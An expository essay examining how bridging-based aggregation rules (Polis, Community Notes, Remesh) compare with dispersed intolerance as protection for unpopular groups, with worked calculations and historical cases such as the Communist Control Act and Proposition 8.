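# Bridging-based aggregation as a designed substitute for dispersed intolerance

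## Two ways an unpopular group can escape a hostile majority

In dispersed intolerance, which political scientists usually call pluralistic intolerance, many people would deny rights to some group but disagree about which one. An unpopular group can then keep its rights even if few people believe in rights for everybody, because the people who want to silence that group are too few to win a vote.

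A bridging rule can also achieve the same result. It accepts or ranks an item (a comment, a proposal, a correction to a social media post) by its support across groups that usually disagree, rather than by its total support. A proposal that only one camp favours then fails, however large the camp. X, formerly Twitter, uses a bridging rule to decide which user-written corrections appear under posts, and some researchers have used bridging rules to collect public input for AI systems.

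Survey researchers developed the idea of dispersed intolerance while trying to measure how tolerant Americans were, and technologists developed bridging-based aggregation while looking for ways to make online argument less destructive.

### Tolerance presumes dislike

Political scientists use "tolerance" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, where a tolerant person is someone who dislikes few people. *Political Tolerance and Democratic Practice* (Marcus, Sullivan and colleagues, 1995) holds that political tolerance requires citizens and leaders to secure full rights of expression and participation for groups they find objectionable. Because the objection is part of the definition, someone who likes atheists, or has never thought about them, shows no tolerance by letting an atheist speak. Intolerance, in the same sense, is a willingness to take rights away from a group one objects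 to. The target group is the group whose rights or standing are at stake.

This definition makes it hard to measure tolerance with a fixed list of groups. Samuel Stouffer ran the pioneering survey on the subject in 1954, asking Americans what rights they would allow a Communist. In the 1970s the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, adopted his approach and added more groups. The list included communists, atheists and homosexuals on the left, and racists and militarists on the right (Mutz 2023, *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era*). Over the years respondents became much more willing to let most of these groups speak, and many scholars concluded that Americans had grown more tolerant.

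A person who would have stopped a Communist from speaking in 1954 but allowed it in 1977 might have kept the same principles and only become less afraid of communists. A survey question about a fixed group cannot distinguish this from a change in principles, because the respondents include both people who detest the group and people who don't mind it, in proportions that change from decade to decade.

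*An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* (Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus, 1979) proposed a way round this, now known as the least-liked method. The interviewer shows each respondent a list of controversial groups from both left and right and asks which one the respondent dislikes most. The interviewer then asks whether members of that group should be allowed to teach in public schools or hold public rallies, and whether the government should tap their phones. One respondent may choose the Ku Klux Klan and another communists, but both must decide what to allow the group they dislike most. With this method, Sullivan and colleagues found little change in American tolerance between the 1950s and the 1970s.

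The method's results depend on which groups are listed. Mutz points out that one study included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army shortly after both had engaged in violence, so respondents who refused them rights could have been expressing only a dislike of violence. A more important limit for the argument that follows is that the basic method records only one target per person. A respondent who names the Klan may be just as willing to silence communists, but the method would not record it.

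### Why scattered targets may be harmless

Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus argued in *Political Tolerance and American Democracy* (1982) that Americans were probably as intolerant as ever, but that the targets of their intolerance had changed and were now spread over many groups. They used this to explain why so many disliked groups were left alone. In their chapter on the distribution of target groups, they held that dispersed intolerance was safer for society than intolerance aimed at a few groups, because a majority can silence a group only if most people want that particular group silenced.

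The distribution of hostility can decide whether a ban passes. Suppose that 80 of 100 citizens each want to ban one group's rallies, and that their hostility is divided evenly among eight groups. If the citizens vote on each ban separately, all eight fail because each has only ten supporters. If 60 of the 80 instead target the same group, that ban passes by 60 votes to 40, even though the number of intolerant citizens has not changed.

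The arithmetic assumes that the 70 people who, in the first case, have a different group in mind won't join the ten against this one. Sniderman (2023) sums up the thesis in *Political Realism* by writing that the only thing saving us is "the happenstance that we disagree on who we dislike most". Mutz recounts that Sniderman and others had objected in 1991 that people who tolerate the extreme left are unlikely to defend the extreme right. That is probably true, but it doesn't defeat the thesis, because the 20 tolerant citizens still outvote the ten if the 70 merely stay at home. The danger is that the 70 join in, and James Gibson, a political scientist, argued in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America* (1986) that people who support repression of the left also support repression of the right.

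James Madison had made a related argument two centuries earlier. In *Federalist 10*, a 1787 essay defending the proposed US constitution, he observed that civilised nations divide into landed, manufacturing, mercantile and monied interests, and many lesser ones. Legislators who make laws about these interests are both judges and parties to the case. Madison thought oppression by a majority was most likely in small societies. They have few factions, so one faction often makes up a majority, and its members live close enough together to organise. A large republic has more factions, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and any majority that does will have more trouble acting together.

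Madison wrote about interests and Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus wrote about dislikes, but the protection works in much the same way. Madison was more hopeful about what a designer can do. He thought the makers of a constitution could increase the variety of factions by enlarging the republic, whereas the three survey researchers took the spread of dislikes as given.

### American Communists in the 1950s

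Focused intolerance occurs when most intolerant people are intolerant of the same group. American Communists in the 1950s are the standard example. Stevens (2019), in *Intolerance and Repression in the United States a Half-Century After McCarthyism*, reports that only 2.3% of 4,933 respondents in Stouffer's survey would have left all of an admitted Communist's rights intact. Good Authority's *Is Joe McCarthy Still with Us* reports that 68% in the survey would not have let a Communist give a speech.

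In August 1954 Congress set out to outlaw the Communist Party. The U.S. Congress' *Communist Control Act of 1954* ended whatever "rights, privileges, and immunities" the party held as a legal body. The act's findings describe the party as "relatively small numerically" and unlikely to reach its ends by lawful politics, but dangerous because it served a foreign power and was willing to use force. On paper, the party lost several rights, including the rights to hold a bank account, sign a lease, sue in court and appear on a ballot, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communist Control Act of 1954*.

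Hubert Humphrey, a liberal Democratic senator from Minnesota, sponsored the bill. Time's *National Affairs Frivolity* (1954), written just after Congress passed it, explained that Humphrey wanted to deflect the Republican charge that Democrats were soft on Communism. Republicans said they preferred something less drastic but could not risk opposing the bill. The Senate passed it by 79 votes to 0 and the House by 265 to 2. Unlike the Communist Party, labour unions had friends in Congress, and they fared better. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes a rival proposal that would have stripped unions of all legal rights if the government judged them Communist-dominated. Humphrey's act instead declared the party illegal and gave union members a way to reorganise and keep their contracts.

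Time doubted that the act would affect the party at all, and the government rarely enforced it before Congress repealed most of it. Public anger may not have driven events either. In *Political Intolerance and Political Repression During the McCarthy Red Scare*, Gibson compared public and elite opinion with the repressive laws that states adopted in those years and concluded that elites were generally responsible for them. The thesis about scattered targets concerns ordinary citizens and majorities, and it doesn't specify how their dislikes become law. Still, the vote in Congress illustrates focused intolerance among lawmakers fairly well, because each party could gain by attacking the target group but not by defending it.

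### A rule that asks for agreement between opponents

The Community Notes programme on X illustrates bridging. Users who sign up as contributors can attach short notes to posts that may mislead, and rate notes written by other contributors. The encyclopedia article *Community Notes* describes, for instance, notes that contradicted posts claiming that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was unpopular among Ukrainians.

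If contributors who favour military aid to Ukraine rate such a note helpful and contributors who oppose the aid rate it unhelpful, the note stays hidden, even if the first camp is five times as large as the second. It appears under the post only if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. X's documentation states that Community Notes "doesn't work by majority rules" and that a note needs agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in their past ratings. The programme does not need to ask contributors about party or ideology, because their past ratings show who tends to disagree with whom.

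Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has adopted a similar system. The page for Meta's *Community Notes* states the same condition and adds that no note appears without enough agreement. Every bridging rule needs a default for cases where there is no agreement. On X and Facebook, the default is that the post appears without a note.

Polis, an open-source tool for large public consultations, applies the idea to opinions. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike into opinion clusters and gives prominence to statements that find support in every cluster. Governments have used it for real decisions, most notably in Taiwan. In a hypothetical consultation on electric scooters, 80 of the 100 participants fall into a cluster of annoyed pedestrians and 20 into a cluster of riders. One participant writes,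 "Riders should park only in marked bays," and 70% of each cluster agrees. Another writes, "The city should ban scooters from the centre," and 95% of the pedestrians agree, but only 10% of the riders do.

The ban wins a simple count, with 78 supporters against 70 for the parking bays. A bridging rule reverses the order because the parking statement has solid support on both sides, while the ban has almost none among riders. In this small case the rule protects an unpopular minority from a hostile majority, but only because the riders are numerous and like-minded enough to form their own cluster.

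### What bridging was meant to do

Ovadya (2022) named and defined the approach in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center that cited Polis and Birdwatch (now Community Notes) as early examples. The report focused on social media feeds. Most large platforms rank posts by expected engagement, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. Threats and attacks hold people's attention, so this ranking rewards politicians, journalists and entertainers for dividing their audiences. Bridging-based ranking would reward material that draws positive reactions from audiences who usually disagree, even on divisive topics. Ovadya feared that a society could pass a threshold of division beyond which its democracy would stop working, and wanted platforms to help reduce division.

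In 2023 Ovadya and Luke Thorburn extended the idea from feeds to public consultations and face-to-face discussions with a human facilitator. They wanted bridging to increase mutual understanding and trust across divides, so that people can argue, deliberate and cooperate productively. They regarded some conflict as valuable and did not want everyone to hold the same opinions.

None of this guarantees minority rights, and bridging's proponents did not design it to protect minorities. Ovadya allowed that a heavy-handed version of bridging might hamper necessary activism, which is often how an unpopular group wins its rights. Ovadya and Thorburn went further, conceding that some people on the left and some on the right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, that such a prejudice would count as a bridge, and that designers might have to add constraints to keep it out.

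Nobody controls whether intolerance stays dispersed. No legislature can order citizens to go on disliking different groups, and a war or a skilful demagogue might turn most of them against the same one within a few years. A bridging rule is a design choice, so a platform or government can adopt it, publish it and keep it in force as opinion shifts. If it protected unpopular groups equally well, their safety would no longer depend on intolerance happening to stay dispersed.

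But a bridging rule still depends on how people vote. A rule that required support from both Democrats and Republicans would easily have approved the Communist Control Act, because most members of each cluster disliked the Communist Party. The scooter riders, by contrast, had a cluster to themselves. Can a designed rule protect unpopular groups as unplanned disagreement does, and can it protect groups in the Communists' position as well as those in the riders'?

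## How bridging rules calculate agreement

Every bridging rule starts from a record of who approved what. The designer then decides how to sort people into sides and how to combine the sides' support into a single result. Different decisions can produce different winners from the same votes.

In the scooter consultation of 80 pedestrians and 20 riders, 70% of each cluster supported the marked parking bays, while 95% of pedestrians but only 10% of riders supported the ban. Suppose another participant writes, "Scooters should go no faster than 15 km/h," and 90% of pedestrians and 50% of riders agree. On a simple count, the speed cap wins with 82 supporters, ahead of the ban and the parking bays.

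### A threshold in every cluster

The simplest bridging rule accepts a statement only if support reaches a set threshold, for example 60%, in every cluster. The parking bays pass. The ban fails because too few riders support it. The speed cap is the most popular of the three statements, but it fails too, because only half the riders want it.

A cluster's size makes no difference to the result. A statement needs 12 of the 20 riders, so nine riders can stop it by withholding their support. Among the pedestrians, 33 would have to withhold theirs. Nine opponents scattered among the pedestrians could not stop it, even if they felt as strongly as the riders do. A minority gets a veto under this rule only if it is a large enough share of some cluster.

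Setting the threshold requires a judgement about how much agreement is enough. The speed cap would pass at 50%, but all three statements would fail at 75% and the default would apply. Each additional cluster also makes agreement harder, since its members can block a statement that everyone else accepts.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules mathematically. It describes a rule similar to the threshold, used on Remesh, an online consultation platform that the United Nations used in its peacebuilding work in Libya. Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, which gives the parking bays 0.70, the speed cap 0.50 and the ban 0.10. Requiring a score of at least 0.60 therefore means requiring at least 60% approval in every group. Remesh's organisers usually define the groups beforehand, for example as Israelis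 and Palestinians, so a participant's declared identity can decide which group their vote counts in. Polis and Community Notes instead work out the sides from the votes.

### The Polis score

Polis sets no bar. It gives each statement a group-aware consensus score and lets the organisers sort the statements by it. For each opinion cluster, the software estimates the chance that a member will agree with the statement:

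estimated agreement = (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Polis then multiplies the estimates for all the clusters. This formula appears in *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' paper on the tool's methods, and in *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis.

If everyone in the scooter consultation votes on every proposal, 56 of the 80 pedestrians and 14 of the 20 riders agree with the parking bays. The estimated agreement rates are 57/82 and 15/22, and their product is 0.47. The speed cap scores 73/82 × 11/22, or 0.45. The ban scores 77/82 × 3/22, or 0.13.

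The extra 1 and 2 matter when few people have voted. Without any votes, the estimate is one half, and the software never divides by zero. If only three riders have seen the ban and all three disagree, the estimate for riders is 1/5, or 0.20. If all 20 have seen it and disagree, the estimate is 1/22, or about 0.05. So a small cluster's opposition has less effect until enough of its members have voted. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Representative Comments*, passes count as votes, so a participant who passes lowers the score as much as one who disagrees.

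The Computational Democracy Project wants the score to counter the tyranny of the majority. It explains that one small group united against a statement can keep the score low even if every other group supports the statement unanimously. For example, a statement that all 80 pedestrians support and all 20 riders oppose scores under 0.05, while one that splits both groups in half scores 0.25.

A lukewarm cluster has much less power to keep a statement's score low. Because the score is a product, strong support in one cluster can make up for weaker support in another. A fourth statement with 65% support in each cluster would pass a 60% threshold in both and score 0.41. The speed cap fails that threshold among riders but scores higher, at 0.45, because so many pedestrians support it.

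The product also favours small clusters. Blair and colleagues show this with two groups that make up 70% and 30% of the participants. Suppose 60 people out of 100 approve a comment. If approval is equally common in both groups, 42 members of the large group and 18 of the small one approve, and the product of the two rates is 0.36. If instead 30 people in each group approve, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the product rises to 0.43, the highest possible for 60 approvals, even though most of the large group doesn't approve the comment.

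This happens because the product depends on how many pairs of supporters come from opposite groups. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs when the groups have equal support rates and 30 × 30 = 900 when they have equal numbers of supporters. Blair and colleagues treat the Polis and Remesh scores as two different ideas of bridging. Polis's score grows with the number of connections across the divide, while Remesh's is highest when supporters come from the groups in proportion to the groups' sizes.

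A score is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the number of clusters. If the added 1 and 2 are ignored, a statement with 70% support in every cluster scores 0.49 with two clusters and 0.17 with five. Organisers can use the scores to rank statements within one consultation, but they have to choose the cutoff for agreement themselves.

### How Polis finds its clusters

Small and colleagues describe how the software builds the clusters. It first puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant has not seen a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote on that statement. It drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, because they would otherwise clump together in the middle.

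The software then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the votes vary most. Participants who vote alike land close together. Those who have voted on few statements tend to sit near the centre, so the software moves them outwards by a factor that grows with the number of statements they have not voted on.

Polis divides the map using k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centre points, then repeatedly assigns each participant to the nearest point and moves each point to the middle of its participants. The software tries two to five clusters and chooses the number that best combines similarity within clusters with difference between them, once that number has come out best four times in a row.

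Nobody has to state a party, religion or occupation. But people who share an identity form their own cluster only if their votes set them apart on the map, which keeps only the two largest patterns of difference. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* acknowledges that there is no single right way to detect groups and that k-means can find only a limited range of patterns. The nonprofit also warns that the consensus score can vary greatly with the choice of groups.

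The scooter consultation shows how much the choice of clusters can affect a proposal's score. Suppose the consultation covers the whole transport budget and the widest disagreement is about car taxes. The software then finds two clusters of 50, each with 40 pedestrians and 10 riders. If pedestrians and riders vote on the ban as before, 39 people in each cluster support it. The ban's score rises from 0.13 to 0.59, ahead of the parking bays at 0.48, and it would also pass a 60% threshold in both clusters.

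Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division of the participants, because it may miss other divisions that matter. Their alternative uses no clusters. To score the parking bays, it takes every other statement in turn, divides the participants into those who approve that statement and those who don't, measures support for the parking bays on each side, and averages the results. In tests on votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, these scores were significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's. A small group might also benefit, since any statement that separates it from everyone else makes it one of the two sides in that division. In a consultation with 200 statements, though, one such division contributes only about a two-hundredth of the average.

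### The Community Notes formula

Community Notes began with something close to majority voting. A note appeared if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful, so a camp that supplied nearly all the raters could get a note shown without support from any other camp. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that Community Notes switched to a bridging rule on 28 February 2022.

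The new rule uses matrix factorisation, a technique best known from film recommendations. A streaming service can use it to estimate how well films match a viewer's taste and recommend the best matches. Community Notes uses it to estimate how well a note matches a rater's viewpoint, then discounts that match and measures how much approval remains.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper in which Twitter's staff introduced the method, predict each rating as a sum:

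predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The global mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept adjusts for one person's leniency, so approval from someone who likes almost every note counts for less. The rater factor and note factor are positions on a single axis of viewpoint, with zero as neutral. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it determines whether the note appears.

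This method can place a rater at any point along the axis, whereas Polis sorts people into clusters. "Camps" is usually shorthand for the two sides of zero. The program starts with no information about anyone's viewpoint and adjusts all the intercepts and factors together until its predictions come close to the actual ratings. People who rate the same notes the same way end up close together on the axis.

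Many combinations of intercepts and factors can fit the ratings about equally well. To choose between them, the program minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) used the same values, which match X's published code, when they refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings in *Two Fault Lines*.

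The program penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. Suppose that only raters with a factor of +1 have rated a note, that all of them call it helpful, and that the baseline (the global mean plus the rater intercept) is 0.2. The remaining 0.8 could mean that the note is good or that it suits this camp. Any note intercept and note factor that add up to 0.8 would fit the ratings perfectly. The combination with the smallest penalty is an intercept of 0.13 and a factor of 0.67, so the program attributes most of the approval to viewpoint. The intercept stays near 0.13 however many more raters from the same camp call the note helpful.

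In the 2022 paper, a note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it is at most −0.08. Notes in between need more ratings and stay hidden from ordinary users. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by staff who run Community Notes at X, reports that the publication threshold is still typically 0.40 and that the deployed system still uses one axis. It also reports that Meta's system, like X's, uses matrix factorisation.

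### Two notes worked through

Suppose a large camp of 80 raters sits at +1 on the axis and a small camp of 20 sits at −1. The baseline is again 0.2 for everyone, and we can leave out the penalties. The large camp gives Note A an average rating of 1.0, and the small camp gives it 0.1. Both camps give Note B an average of 0.7.

Note A has the higher raw mean, (80 × 1.0 + 20 × 0.1)/100 = 0.82, against 0.70 for Note B. To fit the ratings of Note A, the model has to satisfy two equations:

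0.2 + note intercept + note factor = 1.0

0.2 + note intercept − note factor = 0.1

Adding the two camps' equations cancels the note factor and gives Note A an intercept of 0.35. Subtracting the baseline of 0.20 from the midpoint between the camps, (1.0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, gives the same result. Note A's factor is 0.45. Its intercept is below the 0.40 threshold, so the note stays hidden. Note B has a midpoint of 0.70 and a factor of zero. Its intercept is 0.50, which is above the threshold, so the note appears.

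| | Large camp (80) | Small camp (20) | Raw mean | Midpoint | Note intercept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.35 | hidden |
| Note B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | appears |

The raw mean depends on the camp sizes, 80 and 20, but the two equations don't include them. If the large camp grew to 8,000 people with the same opinions, Note A's raw mean would approach 1.0, but its intercept would remain 0.35. A note scores higher with moderate approval from both camps than with enthusiasm from one and rejection from the other, whichever camp is larger.

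The midpoint alone is a loose test of evenness. If the large camp rates a note 1.0, the small camp only has to rate it 0.2 to bring the midpoint to 0.60 and the intercept to 0.40. The deployed system therefore also limits the note factor, which Andreou and Sirivianos report must lie between −0.5 and +0.5. A note that divides raters too sharply stays hidden even if its intercept is high enough.

How many notes this limit hides depends on how far apart the raters' factors are. Selvam and colleagues treat −0.5 to +0.5 as covering most of the range of real rater factors. If one camp is at −0.5 and the other at +0.5, the note factor equals the gap between their average ratings. A note with average ratings of 0.95 and 0.35 would have a midpoint of 0.65 and an intercept of 0.45, which is high enough for it to appear, but the limit would hide it because its factor would be 0.60.

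The example also assumes that zero lies halfway between the camps. Suppose the camps are just as far apart, but zero lies nearer the large one, with the large camp at +0.4 and the small camp at −1.6. Note A's intercept then rises to 0.62, and the note appears. This intercept equals the note's raw mean minus the baseline because the positions average zero across the 100 raters. Whenever they do, the intercept gives every rater equal weight, as a simple average does.

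The penalty on rater factors is smallest when raters' positions average zero, which puts zero closer to the larger camp and so favours it. If each camp has its own favourite notes, the penalty on note intercepts moves zero back towards the midpoint between the camps, because a zero near one camp gives that camp's favourites large intercepts. Where zero ends up depends on the ratings, so a real fit may give the camps only roughly equal weight.

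Wojcik and colleagues found some evidence that the method broadened notes' appeal. In a December 2021 survey of Twitter users, the share of Republicans who found notes helpful was about ten percentage points higher for notes the method selected than for notes selected by simpler methods. For Democrats, the share was about three points higher. Still, nearly 80% of Democrats called the selected notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

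### Filters and further models

The published formula is the core of a longer procedure. Most people rate few notes and most notes get few ratings, so the 2022 version left out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. It fitted the model once and gave every remaining note a provisional label. It then removed people who had written too many unhelpful notes and raters whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, and fitted the model again. These checks removed roughly half of the raters.

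Wojcik and colleagues wanted to keep very low-quality raters from influencing the scores. But the check on early ratings measures agreement with the provisional result, so a rater can fail it by being careless or by sincerely disagreeing with a judgement that both camps share. The check could therefore remove a dissenting minority's ratings before the final calculation.

X has added a good deal to the algorithm since then. Andreou and Sirivianos list further models for particular topics and groups of raters, minimum numbers of helpful ratings, and filters based on the reasons raters give. Selvam and colleagues mention checks for cliques of people who rate together, and a waiting period in which a provisionally helpful note collects more ratings. A note's intercept alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the note will appear.

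The intercept still predicts X's decisions well. As a check on their method, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated intercepts with a one-axis model and compared them with what X actually decided. A randomly chosen published note has a higher intercept than a randomly chosen rejected one about 99% of the time. The figure falls to 88% when the comparison includes the many notes that X neither published nor rejected, so the additional models and filters probably matter most for those.

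### What the calculation leaves out

X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone can check what goes into the result. The core model uses who rated which note and how, but not the note's wording. Polis likewise computes its clusters and scores from the votes alone, although moderators can remove statements before anyone votes on them.

Past ratings are the only evidence of who disagrees with whom, so the axis may not match anything raters would recognise as their identity. Bertani and colleagues caution against reading it as a direct measure of political ideology, because it may also reflect other kinds of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos argue that a single axis may be too few, citing signs of a separate division over trust in institutions. Two people who differ strongly on something the axis doesn't capture can look like allies, and their agreement then gets little weight.

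A statement's subject does not affect its score. If 70% of pedestrians and 70% of riders support a statement, it gets the same score whether it concerns parking bays or the rights of a group that both clusters dislike.

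## When each arrangement blocks a hostile proposal, and when it fails

The scooter riders were safe because they had a cluster to themselves. A smaller group may not have its own cluster, and then its safety depends on what everyone else thinks of it.

Suppose a consultation has two opinion clusters of 100 people each, and everyone votes on every proposal. Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than 100 of the 200 people support it. Under the bridging rule, it needs at least 60 supporters in each cluster. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that used a closely related rule, the lowest-group score, which Remesh also uses. The table below also gives the Polis score, which has no pass mark.

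A restrictive proposal takes rights or standing away from a target group, and a protective proposal secures these for it. The restrictive proposals here are bans on a group's public rallies. The target group is too small to form a cluster, so its few members are scattered among the 200 or absent.

| Proposal | Cluster A | Cluster B | Overall support | Majority rule | 60% in each cluster | Polis score |
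|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on one of several disliked groups | 20 | 20 | 20% | fails | fails | 0.04 |
| Ban that one side wants | 90 | 15 | 52.5% | passes | fails | 0.14 |
| Ban on a group both sides dislike | 70 | 70 | 70% | passes | passes | 0.48 |
| Protection that one side wants | 80 | 35 | 57.5% | passes | fails | 0.28 |
| Package banning each side's enemy | 65 | 65 | 65% | passes | passes | 0.42 |

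The two rules can disagree only about proposals with between 101 and 159 supporters. Any proposal the bridging rule accepts has at least 120 supporters, so it would also win a majority. Any proposal with 160 or more supporters passes both rules, because neither cluster can supply more than 100 of them and so each must supply at least 60. The bridging rule therefore only adds a requirement to majority rule. It blocks every ban that a majority would reject, but it also can't pass a protection that lacks majority support.

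### Scattered and one-sided dislike

The population in the example of a ban on one of several disliked groups is very intolerant. In each of the two clusters, 80 people want to ban somebody, but they split evenly over which of four groups to ban. Each ban therefore has only 20 supporters per cluster, or 40 in all, and fails under both rules, so the target group doesn't need bridging to protect it here.

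The protection lasts only while the 120 people who want to ban some other group refuse to join in. A majority for this ban would need 61 of them, while the bridging rule would need 80 (40 from each cluster). So bridging gives the target group a somewhat larger margin if intolerant people start to help one another, even though the result in the table is the same.

Bridging is most useful against a ban that one side wants. Cluster A supports the ban almost unanimously and cluster B mostly doesn't, so majority rule passes it by 105 votes to 95. California's Proposition 8 passed by a similar margin in 2008, with about 52% of the vote, and ended same-sex marriage in the state months after its supreme court had allowed it. A measure with 52% support overall can't have 60% in every cluster, however the clusters are drawn, so the bridging rule would have stopped it.

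A requirement of 60% support overall would have stopped it too. Two bans with 140 supporters each show what bridging adds to an ordinary supermajority. One has 70 supporters in each cluster, and the other has all 100 members of cluster A and 40 of cluster B. A supermajority rule treats them alike, whereas the bridging rule accepts the first and rejects the second. The Polis score separates them much less sharply, at 0.48 and 0.40, because unanimous support in cluster A offsets much of the resistance in cluster B.

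Indifferent people can also protect a target group under a bridging rule, if they take part. Suppose that in cluster B only 15 people want the one-sided ban, 15 oppose it and 70 don't care. In an ordinary election the 70 stay home and the ban wins by 105 votes to 25. On Polis, if the 70 see the statement and press "pass", their passes count as votes and the score stays at 0.14. If they don't respond to it, the software estimates cluster B's agreement as 16/32, based on the other 30 people, and the score rises to 0.45.

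Community Notes relies on whoever chooses to rate. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, observe that a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of all notes, and that the notes they score are not a random selection. If the only members of a camp who rate notes about a group are those who dislike that group, the camp will look more hostile than it is.

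### Dislike that both sides share

A shared target is a group that most members of each opposing cluster dislike. In the table, 70 people in each cluster want to ban its rallies, and the ban passes under both rules. It passes because these 140 people agree on the target, even though the population is less intolerant than the one with scattered dislikes, where 160 people wanted some ban.

This ban also has the highest Polis score in the table. A harmless proposal with exactly 60 supporters in each cluster, which would just pass the threshold, scores 0.36. An organiser who sorts the statements by score to look for common ground will therefore find the ban near the top. A majority vote also produces the ban, but the result isn't labelled as agreement between opponents.

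Ovadya and Thorburn conceded that a prejudice found on both left and right would count as a bridge, and they took this as a sign that bridging may be too neutral a goal. In the model, a ban needs the support of 60 people in each cluster, so a prejudice can exist on both sides without being common enough to pass one. If 50 people in each cluster held it, the ban would fail under both rules. But once the prejudice is common enough for the ban to pass, nothing in the calculation counts against it. Any constraint of the kind Ovadya and Thorburn wanted has to come from outside the measure of agreement.

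One of the ranking systems in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment with social media feeds, chose what people read using a rule very similar to the model's threshold. It replaced ordinary posts about politics and social issues with posts it classed as bridging. A language model estimated how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat, and the post qualified if it scored at least 3 with both. The test had no third score for the people the post was about, so a post disparaging people whom both sides disliked could in principle pass, just as a post about a flood-relief effort could.

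The shared target is slightly better off under bridging in one respect. To defeat the ban in a majority vote, the target's defenders would have to change 40 people's minds. Under the bridging rule, they can concentrate on whichever cluster is easier to persuade, where 11 converts would bring support down to 59. This helps if the group has friends in one cluster who can argue for it, but its enemies can use the same method to block proposals the group needs passed.

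### What the target group's own votes can do

Members of the target group may not be able to block a ban by voting against it. Under the threshold rule, they would need 41 opponents in one cluster. If three people in each cluster belong to the group, and they are already among the 30 who oppose the ban, their votes don't raise the total above 30.

Community Notes places raters on a continuous range of viewpoints, so one might hope that a few dissenters in the middle would carry special weight. Members of a target group could well end up there, since they may side with different camps on different subjects or may have rated very few notes. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalty on rater factors keeps newcomers near zero, so the model treats them as neutral until enough ratings accumulate.

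When a rater's viewpoint score is zero, the model makes no viewpoint adjustment to their disapproval. It is still only one rating. Goyal and colleagues show that, with the other parameters held fixed, the note intercept is almost a plain average of the viewpoint-adjusted ratings, with every rater weighted equally.

Suppose both camps hold an unflattering belief about a small religious sect, and a note repeats it. Of 100 raters, 97 belong to the two camps, and each camp gives the note an average rating of 0.70. The other three are members of the sect who sit at zero on the axis and rate the note 0. The overall average falls to 97 × 0.70/100, or about 0.68. With a baseline of 0.20 and the penalties left out, the note intercept drops from 0.50 to 0.48, still well above the publication threshold of 0.40. At least 15 of the 100 raters would have to be dissenters like these to keep the note hidden.

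Three dissenters matter more if they all belong to a small camp. Suppose they belong to a camp of 20 that faces a camp of 80, and everyone else again gives the note 0.70 on average. Their zeros lower the small camp's average to about 0.60 and the midpoint between the two camps' averages to 0.65. The intercept falls to 0.45, which is still high enough for the note to appear.

Some improvements to the algorithm could make the dissenters' position worse. Goyal and colleagues worry that weighting all raters equally lets careless and strategic raters distort the result, and they propose giving more weight to people whose ratings, after adjusting for viewpoint, track the estimated quality of notes. On 45 million ratings from the months before the 2024 US presidential election, their version needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy, which would make it faster. But the quality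 estimates come from the ratings themselves, so sect members who often reject notes that both camps accept would look like poor judges, and their zeros would count for less.

They may also be penalized for supporting a note that defends them. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes a rule that counts a note as not helpful if its intercept falls below −0.05. That status can bring negative feedback for the note's author and for the raters who marked it helpful. People who support a true correction may therefore receive negative feedback if both camps reject it.

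### When the group needs something to pass

In the cases so far, blocking a proposal has helped the target group. Blocking the protection that one side wants hurts the group instead. That protection has 115 supporters out of 200 and would pass by majority, but the bridging rule blocks it because only 35 of them are in cluster B. The rule applies the same test to the one-sided ban.

The outcome then depends on the default. If the law already lets the group hold rallies, the one-sided ban fails and the group can keep holding them. If the law already forbids the rallies, a repeal with 57.5% support also fails and they remain forbidden. If the bridging rule had been in force in California while same-sex marriage was legal there, it would have blocked Proposition 8. If the rule had come into force a year later, it would have blocked a repeal of Proposition 8 with the support shown in the table.

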